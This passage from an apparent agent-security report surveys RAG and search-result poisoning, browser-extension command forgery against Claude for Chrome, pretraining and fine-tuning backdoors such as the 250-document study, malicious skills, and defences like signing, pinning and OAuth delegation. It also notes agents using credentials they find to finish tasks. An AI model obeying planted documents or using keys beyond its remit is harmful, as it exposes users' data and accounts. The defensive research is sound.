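Some attacks do not disguise who wrote the text. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers. An author can bias the agent towards a good score by praising the work in the submission itself, even if the agent knows who wrote the praise. The 2026 paper argues that the decision should depend only on the parts of the data relevant to the task, so that adding irrelevant persuasion does not change it. This is hard to enforce because the agent has to read the submission to judge it. Provenance can at least show that the author has an interest in the result.

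Search-based assistants face the same problem. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever converts the question and every stored document into lists of numbers called embeddings. It then passes the documents most similar to the question, often the top five, to the language model. Zou and colleagues explain that a planted document works only if the retriever selects it and it then leads the model to give the attacker's answer. They wrote each document in two parts, one to meet each condition. When they added five such documents per question to a database of 2.7 million, the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time on one set of questions.

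Later attacks needed only one document per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) imposes this limit so that the attack takes fewer resources and is harder to notice. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) extends the single-document attack to questions that require combining several facts. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote documents saying that the correct answer used to be right but that events, which they invented, had changed it. The documents also cited invented authorities in support. This worked for 61% to 91% of questions, depending on the model and the question set. But the four models were small, and for one question set the collection contained fewer than 130 genuine passages, so the planted documents had little competition.

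Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested retrieval in eleven full collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. They planted a single text per question, containing an instruction that had nothing to do with the question. The retriever never selected it. When they added a prefix of about ten tokens, tuned to make the text's embedding resemble the question's, it reached the top five almost every time in most collections. Tuning cost as little as $0.21 per question. (A false document on the right topic, like those in *ToxicRAG*, already resembles the question to some degree.)

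The size of the collection made no observable difference to whether poisoning succeeded. Success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the question, so even a large knowledge base is easy to poison on topics it barely covers. The attacker also has to know or guess which embedding model the system uses. A prefix tuned on one small open model reached the top five retrieved results only 10% of the time on OpenAI's embedding model.

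In an end-to-end test, a user asked a group of agents running GPT-4o to summarize emails on a common topic. One planted email led the agents to send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, in more than 80% of trials. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might refuse the email's instruction, but a better language model would not stop the retriever from selecting the email.

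### Counting writers on the open web

On the open web, an attacker can publish freely but has to get the page into the search results. Most tests assume the page is already there. In *SafeSearch* (2025), Dong, Guo and colleagues inserted one unreliable website into real search results and tested 17 models. GPT-4.1 mini did worst, producing the unsafe output in 90.5% of tests in one set-up. Agents that search repeatedly can be harder to mislead, because they compare sources. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that this often dilutes the influence of a single planted page, but that attacks succeed much more often if the attacker controls one result for every query.

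Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 more recent models with questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced up to three of the top ten results with pages promoting a particular brand, then checked whether the agent recommended it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, while Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4% of cases. False evidence was more effective than commands. Against Gemini 3 Flash, an instruction hidden in a page worked 2.3% of the time, while a made-up fact hidden in the same place worked 18.2% of the time.

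Apparent agreement had an even larger effect. With Gemini 3 Flash, one planted source succeeded 39% of the time, two different ones 55% and three 77%. Repeating the same official-looking page made almost no difference. Success seems to have depended on how many sources looked independent, although one person had written them all. An operator should therefore check how many people could have written the pages before treating their agreement as confirmation. This is difficult on the open web, where one person can run many sites under different names.

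Strong suspicion also makes a model less useful. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked about skills for the agent OpenClaw and supplied only genuine search results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to give a useful answer in all ten cases. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten well, but when the results included planted pages, it recommended an invented skill every time and gave the command to install it.

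A company has more control over its own document store, where it can decide who adds documents and have someone review changes. This should help considerably, because each of these attacks begins with write access. *One Shot Dominance* leaves open how well its attack would work against private stores with strict access controls.

### Who gave the command

A command in the user role may also come from an attacker. The harness puts commands issued in the user's name in that role, so an attacker who can issue them doesn't need to disguise them. Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic browser extension that can act on websites where the user is logged in, had this weakness in 2026. The security firm LayerX found that it accepted commands from any script running on the claude.ai website, where other browser extensions can run scripts. The extension checked which site a message came from, but not which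 script had sent it.

In May, Anthropic limited such outside requests to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Manifold Security then found that another extension could still start these tasks, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in July. Claude for Chrome began a task when the user clicked a certain button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a person or a script produced a click, but Claude for Chrome did not check this, so a rogue extension could create the button and forge the click. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that the May restriction limited the requests outsiders could make without restricting who could make them.

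By default the user had to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode it ran without approval. Manifold Security reported the flaw on 21 May, and The Hacker News found it still present in the current version on 14 July. Rejecting forged clicks would take one line of code. Changing the model made no difference, because the flaw was in the extension.

A related case in November involved Claude Dispatch, which let people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that runs commands on their computer. Weizman showed in *ThisBash Escape* that a browser extension able to control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on that computer, even if the browser was on another computer. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features share the design. An operator should therefore list everyone and everything that can start a task, including users,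 browser extensions, scheduled jobs and other programs.

### Who writes what the support assistant reads

The seven sources of the invented support assistant break down as follows:

| Source | Field | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | all of it, including tool descriptions | company staff and the tools' developers |
| Customer email | message ID, time of arrival | the mail service |
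| Customer email | sender's address | the sender, subject to the mail service's checks |
| Customer email | sender's name, subject, body | anyone |
| Customer record | customer number, orders, payments | the company's billing system |
| Customer record | name, delivery instructions | the customer, through a web form |
| Customer record | support notes | support staff, who may paste in a customer's words |
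| Knowledge base | articles | any of 40 staff, and anyone whose text they copied |
| Web page | contents | the site's owner, and anyone who can post there |
| Memory file | notes | the assistant, drawing on anything it has read |
| Third-party skill | all of it | its publisher, and anyone who can change the publisher's files |

The email body can also contain text that appears to come from the company. Customers usually quote earlier messages when they reply, and they can edit the quotation so that a member of staff seems to have promised a refund. The assistant should look up earlier replies in the company's sent mail, which takes one more search per conversation.

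Any of the 40 staff can change the refund policy in the knowledge base, and the assistant will read the new version whenever a customer asks about refunds. The company could let only two or three people edit those articles. Corrections would take longer, but an attacker would have far fewer accounts through which to change the policy.

The company can have the refund tool use the sender's address to find the customer, then read the order and the amount directly from the billing system, so that the model doesn't have to tell a real order from a fake one in an email. A customer who writes from an unfamiliar address would have to wait for staff to confirm who they are.

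## Checking where models, training data, tools and skills come from

An AI system depends on parts that other people made. The company that runs the support assistant did not train the model or write the third-party skill. An attacker who alters one of these parts can build in harmful behaviour before the assistant receives its first customer email.

| Part | Usual supplier | How an attacker could alter it |
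|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | millions of websites | publish pages or comments that the developer collects |
| Fine-tuning data | the developer, contractors or past users | contribute poisoned examples |
| Model weights | a model developer, often through a hosting site | upload an altered copy |
| Tool server | a software company or a volunteer | change the code, or publish an imitation under a similar name |
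| Tool description | whoever runs the tool server | add instructions for the model |
| Skill | anyone with an account at a registry | hide instructions or code in it, at first or in an update |

Provenance checks verify where a component came from, or that it has not been altered, before the system loads or trusts it. They work well for files but poorly for training data.

### The 250-document study

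In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, mostly copied from the public web. Anyone who can publish online can try to poison that collection with documents that teach the model something harmful. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that ordinary tests miss because it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could poison a model with a fixed number of documents, however much data the model trains on. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which is 260 million tokens for a model that trains on 260 billion. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

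The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

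The behaviour they planted was harmless: the model should produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To measure success, they gave each model 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. For N tokens, it is

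exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)),

where p is the probability of each token. Souly and colleagues counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Extra clean text therefore did not dilute the poison. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

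Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it directly after pretraining, but this choice limits what the study shows. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a side experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data on command. Souly and colleagues also put the documents straight into the training set. Anthropic argues that the main limit on attackers was already getting their text into the data, not the number of documents they could write.

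### Getting poison into the training data

A real attacker has to publish the documents, then hope that a web crawler collects them and that the developer's filters keep them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on other people's web pages. They multiplied three probabilities: that a page has a comment section, that the comment is still there after software extracts the page's text, and that the page passes the filters:

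0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would need to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data, which is feasible with automated posting. The true number could be higher, because Graf and colleagues simulated the comments instead of posting them, and some sites block automated posting in ways their scan could not detect. They also used one open set of filters, and a commercial developer's filters may be stricter. Advertisements would not work for the attacker, because the usual crawlers save the page before the advertisements load.

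Image collections can be easier to poison because some are only lists of links. Anyone who gains control of a linked address can replace the picture after the list's author has checked it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a cost of about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million images. That would be roughly 40,000 images.

### Whether the poison survives later training

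Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the text poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer.

They tried two triggers. An attacker would have to plant the first, a rare string of symbols, in something the agent reads. The second was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. The table gives the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command:

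| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The most effective poison was ordinary prose, such as a technical note, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Fake conversations demonstrating the behaviour reached only 3.2% in the largest model with the file-path trigger. This makes filtering harder, because conversations are easier to spot than ordinary prose.

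These results still do not show that an attacker can take over an agent with 250 documents. A share of 0.1% was roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used the rare string, the largest agent produced the command for 1.4% of prompts, and that result comes from a single training run.

The evidence on model size conflicts. In Hu and colleagues' tests, larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another, and larger models lost more of it in fine-tuning. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the preference rose by 19.0 percentage points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning. In their smallest, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained. Learning a mild preference differs from learning a fixed command, and the model sizes in the two studies barely overlap, so neither result settles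 what happens in a frontier model. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which poisoned fine-tuning data to promote public figures, also found a wider effect in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. Developers should not count on model size or later training to remove poison.

Filters have to be very thorough, since one that removes 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents leaves 250. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping out comments or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, though the model would then learn less from useful public discussions. Some developers have a model rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

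Most companies that use a model cannot inspect its pretraining data, but they can control their own fine-tuning data. If the support company fine-tuned a model on old emails, each example would pair a stranger's email with the reply to it. The company should at least make sure that a member of staff wrote or checked every reply. Otherwise, an attacker who had tricked the assistant into writing a bad reply could also influence the new model trained on it.

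### Model weights

A company that runs an open model usually downloads its weights, the numbers that training produces, from a hosting site. An attacker can upload an altered copy under a similar name or take over the developer's account. Some file formats also allow code to run when a program loads the weights. Formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, prevent this, but the weights can still contain a backdoor.

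Testing the model on ordinary tasks is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model, and almost never produced the command without the trigger. Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so they have to rely on the vendor's checks.

### Tool servers and their descriptions

A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. When the harness connects, the server sends a description of each tool, which the harness adds to the context.

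In tool-description poisoning, an attacker writes instructions for the model into a tool's description. For example, the attacker could add an instruction to a parcel-tracking tool's description to include the customer's payment history in every tracking request. The model reads the description whether or not it calls the tool, so a poisoned description can also change how the model uses other tools, such as the one for refunds. Users approving a tool often see only its name or a shortened description.

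A tool's description can also mislead an agent without containing commands. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies in four other countries, warns that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. It recommends a standard format for descriptions, without persuasive language. It also warns of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a tool under a legitimate tool's name or a similar one, and advises organisations to allow only approved tools and versions.

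If a tool server runs on the company's own machine, staff can check its files like those of any other program. A remote server is harder to check because its operator can change the code at any time without sending the customer a new file. The harness can save the tool descriptions that staff approved and refuse to continue if they change. That would catch a poisoned description added after approval, but the server could also leave its descriptions unchanged and start misusing the data it receives. Whoever approves a remote server is therefore trusting its operator's future conduct as well as its current code, and should set the server's permissions with that in mind.

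### Skills from public registries

A skill is easy to publish and combines two kinds of risk, since its text can instruct the model and its scripts can run on the user's computer. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculator skill with hidden code that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. Malicious skills can also make a harmful step look like part of the job, for example by presenting credential theft as setting up a login (*MalSkillBench*, 2026). *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) notes that a harmless-looking skill can also tell the agent to download a malicious one.

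Audits of skills have reported rates from well under 1% to almost 50%, mainly because they counted different things. To confirm actual malice, Liu and colleagues searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and ran the 4,287 matches in isolated containers baited with fake passwords and keys. Two researchers then reviewed by hand the 762 that behaved suspiciously. *MalSkills* (2026) also used manual review, on 620 skills that its detector had flagged. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an earlier count of vulnerabilities, which can be honest mistakes. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected results from the marketplaces' own scanners. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a report by the technology company Cisco on malicious skills planted in ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw.

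| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | confirmed malicious skills among 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | confirmed malicious skills among about 150,000 | 400 (about 0.27%) |
| *SKILLLITE* | malicious skills planted in ClawHub | over 800 (roughly 20%) |
| *SkillProbe* | skills with at least one vulnerability, among 31,132 | 26.1% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | skills that marketplace scanners flagged | 6% on SkillsDirectory, 23% on Skills.sh, 46.8% on ClawHub |

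The confirmed rates are minimums. Liu and colleagues did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern, and they stopped each run after 60 seconds, so they could have missed behavior that started later.

The scanners' rates greatly overestimate how many skills are malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues checked 2,887 flagged cases to see whether each skill fitted the software project it came from, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That percentage applies to flagged cases, not all skills, and it could be too low because an attacker can build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

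The figure of 20% probably describes a brief period. If 800 skills made up a fifth of ClawHub, it held about 4,000 at the time, and by 9 March 2026 it had 18,412. A few prolific attackers can also change the rates a lot. One was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. The *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills in a copy of ClawHub, describes attackers republishing the same skill under new names. Harmless listings are not independent either. In the sample of 6,309 that *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) examined, publishers on the registry skillsmp had an average of 4.1 listings each. Audits would be more useful if they also reported the share of publishers who are malicious.

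None of these rates applies to tool servers. Liu and colleagues deliberately left MCP servers out, since they work differently.

Registries remove malicious skills, including all 157 that Liu and colleagues reported. But ClawHub scans skills after publication, according to *SkillProbe*, so someone can install a malicious skill before the scan finishes. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries that had security checks. A skill that passes a scan therefore still needs review.

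Control of a skill can also pass to someone else. Some registries only link to a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. If the owner abandons the project, someone else may be able to take over its address, and the skill's listing would look the same afterwards. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven such projects, which affected 121 skills, including one with more than 1,000 installations.

### Hashes, signatures and build attestations

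A hash is a short value that a program calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, changing a single character gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same hash. To check a download, the user calculates its hash and compares it with the expected value. The check only works if the expected value comes from somewhere an attacker cannot change. If the hash is on the same web page as the file, an attacker who controls the page can replace both.

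A digital signature solves this by tying the hash to a key:

1. The publisher creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to users.
2. It calculates the file's hash, h, and uses the private key to produce a signature, s.
3. The user calculates the hash of the download and uses the public key to check that s matches it.

Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature. The user still has to get the right public key and accept only signatures from the expected publisher, because an attacker can sign a file with their own key.

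Model signing applies the same method to a model, which often consists of many large files. A program hashes each file, writes the names and hashes in a list, and signs the list. Verification fails if anyone has changed or removed a file. Some signing services also record each signature in a public log, where publishers can look for signatures they did not make.

A build attestation gives some information about how the publisher made a file, which a signature alone does not. It is a signed record from the service that built the software, and it identifies the file's hash, the source code and the build process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a widely used framework, defines three levels for builds. Level 1 requires the record to exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to keep the signing key away from the people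 and code involved in a build, so that they cannot forge the record. The user checks the signature, compares the hash with the file's, and confirms that the source and the build service are the expected ones.

An attestation could record which code and data went into training a model, but large training runs rarely produce exactly the same weights twice, so an outsider cannot easily confirm the record by repeating the training.

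### Component lists, dataset records and pinned versions

A software bill of materials for an AI system can list models, datasets and licences as well as code. ASD's ACSC recommends consulting existing guidance on these lists when buying agent systems. They are mainly useful when a library or model turns out to be malicious, because a company with good lists can find within minutes every system that contains it. But a supplier can leave something out, by accident or on purpose.

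A dataset record describes where each part of a dataset came from, when the developer collected it, and what the filters removed. Checking a hash of each item would expose the image swap described above, but it would also reject pictures that their owners had only resized. With good records, a developer who discovers a poisoned source can find all the data taken from it, but removing that data's effect from a finished model may require retraining. The record cannot identify poisoned data by itself. If someone posts a false claim in a comment on a legitimate site, the record can list the page accurately without showing that the claim is false.

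Pinning means the system accepts only one specified version until someone approves another. Pinning the file's hash is safest, because a publisher can put a different file under the same version number.

| Check | What a pass proves | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | the file matches the expected hash | that the expected hash came from the publisher |
| Signature, including on a model | someone with the publisher's key signed exactly these files | that they are harmless, or that nobody stole the key |
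| Build attestation | a certain service built the file from certain source code | that the source code is harmless |
| Component list or dataset record | the supplier declared these contents | that the list is complete or the contents are safe |
| Pinned hash | the file is the one the company approved | that the company's review found every problem |

A malicious publisher can pass all of these checks, so a company still has to read or test what it installs and limit the damage that anything it misses could do.

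### A signed skill that changes

Suppose the support assistant's third-party skill contains instructions for handling warranty claims. The publisher signs version 1.4. An employee at the company checks the signature, reads the skill, finds nothing wrong and installs it with automatic updates switched on. Two months later, the assistant installs version 1.5, which nobody at the company has read. The new version contains an instruction to send a copy of each customer's order history to an outside address.

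Which checks would notice depends on how the attacker made the change:

| Check | Attacker replaces the file on the download server | Attacker steals the signing key | Attacker gets the change into the publisher's source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash on the download page | only if the attacker cannot edit the page | no | no |
| Publisher's signature | yes | no | no |
| Required build attestation | yes | yes, unless the attacker can also use the build service | no |
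| Component list | no | no | no |
| Pinned hash of version 1.4 | yes | yes | yes |

The component list would correctly show that version 1.5 is installed, but this helps only once somebody knows that version 1.5 is bad. A scanner might also miss the change, because sending a customer's details to another company can be a normal part of a warranty claim.

The pinned hash works in every column because it blocks all updates. The assistant keeps using version 1.4 until a staff member compares it with the new version and approves the change. For a short text file, that takes a few minutes, and the added instruction would stand out. Scripts take longer and need someone who can read code. Pinning also delays corrections, so the company should review security fixes as soon as they arrive. It can leave other updates for a week or two, which gives other users time to discover a bad release.

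Pinning has a gap if the skill tells the assistant to fetch the current warranty terms from the publisher's website. An attacker could then change the web page without changing the skill, and every check in the table would still pass. The company could close this gap by copying the terms into its knowledge base, though staff would have to keep them up to date.

If version 1.5 has already run, going back to version 1.4 may not be enough. A survey by Dehghantanha et al. lists the update channel as a place where a supply-chain attack can persist, so the company should leave automatic updates off. Staff should also check the assistant's memory file for notes that the bad version caused it to save.

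## Listing what the system can reach and do

An access inventory lists what a system can reach and do, in four columns:

- data the system can read, such as files, mailboxes and databases;
- state it can change, such as records, account settings and money;
- exit channels, meaning any action by which data can leave the system;
- credentials within its reach, including those that no tool is supposed to use.

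The first three columns match the test in the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers. The brief links a tool's risk to the data the tool can access, the state it can modify and whether it can communicate outside set boundaries.

Each entry should describe what the account behind the tool can do, because the tool's name can understate it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of email summarisers that can also delete and send messages. Even a tool that only reads can change something, because some websites confirm a subscription or cancel a booking as soon as anyone, including an agent, opens a certain address.

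### Exits that are easy to miss

Any request to another computer can carry data out, because the web address can contain the data. Suppose a model's reply includes an image hosted on an attacker's site, and the image's address contains a customer's phone number. The program that displays the reply requests the image automatically, so the attacker receives the number without anyone clicking. A link leaks data the same way when someone opens it or a program fetches the page to show a preview.

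Data can leave the system through log entries if an outside company stores the logs or if the log viewer loads images. A coding agent that answers a bug report on a public project publishes whatever it puts in its comment. Search queries, calendar invitations and the names of shared files can also carry data out.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers let their agents automatically fetch only addresses that are already publicly indexed. This blocks any address newly created to carry stolen data, although an attacker could still learn a little from which of several indexed pages the agent opens. Showing replies as plain text completely prevents leaks through images, but it also removes product photos and formatting.

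### Credentials that no tool is meant to use

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that companies often leave API keys and access tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. An API key is a fixed string that a program presents to use a service. It works for anyone who has it and usually gives access to everything the service offers. An agent that can read files or run commands can therefore use any key it finds. NIST warns that an agent may do this to finish a task, even when no attacker is involved.

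Filling in this column requires searching every folder, log and mailbox the system can read for keys and passwords. If the system needs a key to use a service, a separate program can hold the key and add it to outgoing requests. The system can then use the service without being able to copy the key and send it to someone else.

### Whose authority the system uses

An agent can act under its own account, under the user's full account, or with a token that carries part of the user's authority.

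When an AI agent has its own account, its actions are easy to pick out in a log, and an administrator can suspend the account without locking anyone out. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends a distinct identity for every agent. But an account that serves many users must have all the access those users need, so one user can reach data meant for another, as in the earlier salary example.

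An agent that uses the user's full account is limited to what the user may do, but that is usually far more than the task needs. NIST says that people now commonly give agents their personal login details. No one can then tell from the logs whether the person or the agent acted. Some developers offer a logged-out mode, in which the agent can compare prices but cannot read email because it doesn't have the user's credentials.

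A delegated token avoids most of these problems. If U is the set of actions the user may take, A the set the administrator allows the agent, and S the set the token covers, the agent should be able to take only the actions in

U ∩ A ∩ S,

which means those in all three sets.

### Delegated authorisation, step by step

OAuth is the usual standard for delegation, and MCP uses it as its main method for authorising agents. It lets a user give a program limited access without handing over a password:

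1. The harness requests one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as "read email". In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a reporting agent holds scopes to read data and run analyses, while only a human administrator can change settings.
2. The user logs in to an authorisation server, sees the requested scopes and agrees to them.
3. The server issues an access token, which is tied to the user, the scopes and an expiry time.
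4. Before calling a particular service, the harness can exchange this token for a narrower one. The new token identifies the user as the person the action is for and the agent as the acting party.
5. The service checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for that service, and that its scopes cover the request. It can then log both the user and the agent.
6. The token expires, ideally within minutes, and the harness has to request another. If the user has withdrawn consent, the server refuses.

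Short expiry gives a thief less time to use a stolen token. Demonstrating Proof of Possession, an extension to OAuth, makes the sender prove it holds a matching private key, so a copied token is useless on its own. Neither measure stops prompt injection, because an agent that follows a planted instruction presents its own valid token.

A token can only be as narrow as the scopes a service offers. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that scopes cover types of operation but not their details, so a scope for sending email normally allows any recipient. Developers can also choose a broader scope than they need. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the scopes Google publishes for 517 APIs. Where a method lists several scopes, any one is enough, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. MCP's advice is to start with minimal scopes and request more when necessary.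 A newer OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can specify details such as a single account or payment, but only for services that support it.

### Where the chain of delegation breaks

Delegation from a user to one agent works fairly well. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* places the difficulty in longer chains, where agent A delegates to agent B, which then calls agent C. The user's identity or the limits on the task can disappear in several ways:

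- A forwards its own token, so B's actions look like A's.
- B uses its own account, so the service never learns who the user was.
- A describes the job in plain text and leaves out a restriction, as in the earlier invoice example.
- B belongs to another company, whose authorisation server does not recognise the first company's tokens.

Token exchange can record the earlier agents inside each new token. Under the standard, however, services are to base their decision on the current agent and treat the earlier ones as information only. The standard does not require each new token to carry narrower permissions than the last. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as a way to carry the original authorisation along the chain and reduce it at each step.

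A company can keep its chains short by having one harness make all the calls to outside services, while the other agents only return text to it. This is slower when many agents work in parallel, but only one program has to handle tokens correctly.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has not yet published a tested design for agent identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. They asked how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict, and how to decide whether a user may see an answer that combines data from several sources. The project would cover agents inside organisations and, at least at first, exclude agents from untrusted outside sources. It would end with a practice guide containing working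 examples built from commercial technology.

The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By November the NCCoE had released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). It was still collecting feedback and had not published the practice guide. Booth et al. (2026) continued the blog series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. NIST (2026) had finalised its general guidelines on protecting access tokens on 15 September. Companies can already use these guidelines and the OAuth standards, but they have to work out how to combine them for agents.

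### How privileges grow

Joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies describes how an agent's access can grow beyond what anyone intended. The agencies are from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced the guidance on 1 May.

In its procurement scenario, a company deploys an agent to approve purchases and deal with suppliers. To save effort, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges, which include changing contracts and approving payments. No alert goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions.

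In a second scenario, similar to the support assistant, an agent that sorts support tickets gets a third-party scheduling component, which receives broad access at start-up. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions and can still call sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at every call would let the company cut off the component as soon as it noticed the problem. The checks would also slow each call slightly, and the agent would have to stop whenever the permission service was unavailable.

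If agent A accepts everything agent B sends, an attacker who controls B can also steer A and use its access, even if nobody changes a permission. ASD's ACSC recommends authenticating every message between agents, keeping a record of who delegated what, and preventing agents from changing their own privileges. Authentication alone would not have helped in the procurement scenario, because the messages came from the trusted agent.

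Access also grows through ordinary maintenance. *MCP-38* describes tool servers that request more scopes for new features and keep them after those features are removed. An inventory therefore needs a date and an owner so that somebody reviews it again.

### Whether to keep agents to low-risk tasks

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs doing at all. Taken literally, the limits on tasks and access would stop the support assistant from reading customer records, which it needs to answer most of its mail.

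The Frontier Model Forum takes a more permissive position in a brief published a month later, though the brief does not address this advice directly. It warns that restricting an agent's scope can make the agent less useful. Withdrawing permissions after each task, for example, would interfere with recurring jobs such as updating a calendar every day. The Forum would have each deployer weigh usability against security, and it argues that some users have the skill and risk tolerance to use agents in sensitive or high-stakes work. Its members sell the models that run these agents, so they have an interest in wider use, but the loss of usefulness they describe is real. Booth and colleagues also list security agents that handle sensitive data among their possible use cases.

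The agencies' guidance allows for some higher-risk work, since it sets out controls for high-impact actions, including human approval. It also recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which is a better basis for a decision than classifying the whole agent. The support assistant can look up a delivery date with little risk, but a refund sent to the wrong person may be impossible to recover.

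### How much access goes unused

Most measurements of excess permissions come from ordinary software. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, small programs that run on a cloud provider's computers when something triggers them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) collects figures from other studies, including one on GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that build and test code. *SkillScope* (2026), by contrast, looked at agent skills.

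| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Permissions on the Loose* | permissions per serverless application | median of 9 granted, 1 needed |
| *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* | permissions used by accounts in one vendor's cloud data | 1% |
| *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* | GitHub workflows with excess permissions, among 447,000 | 99.8% |
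| *SkillScope* | skills with confirmed over-privileged actions, among 68,312 | 6,590 (9.6%) |

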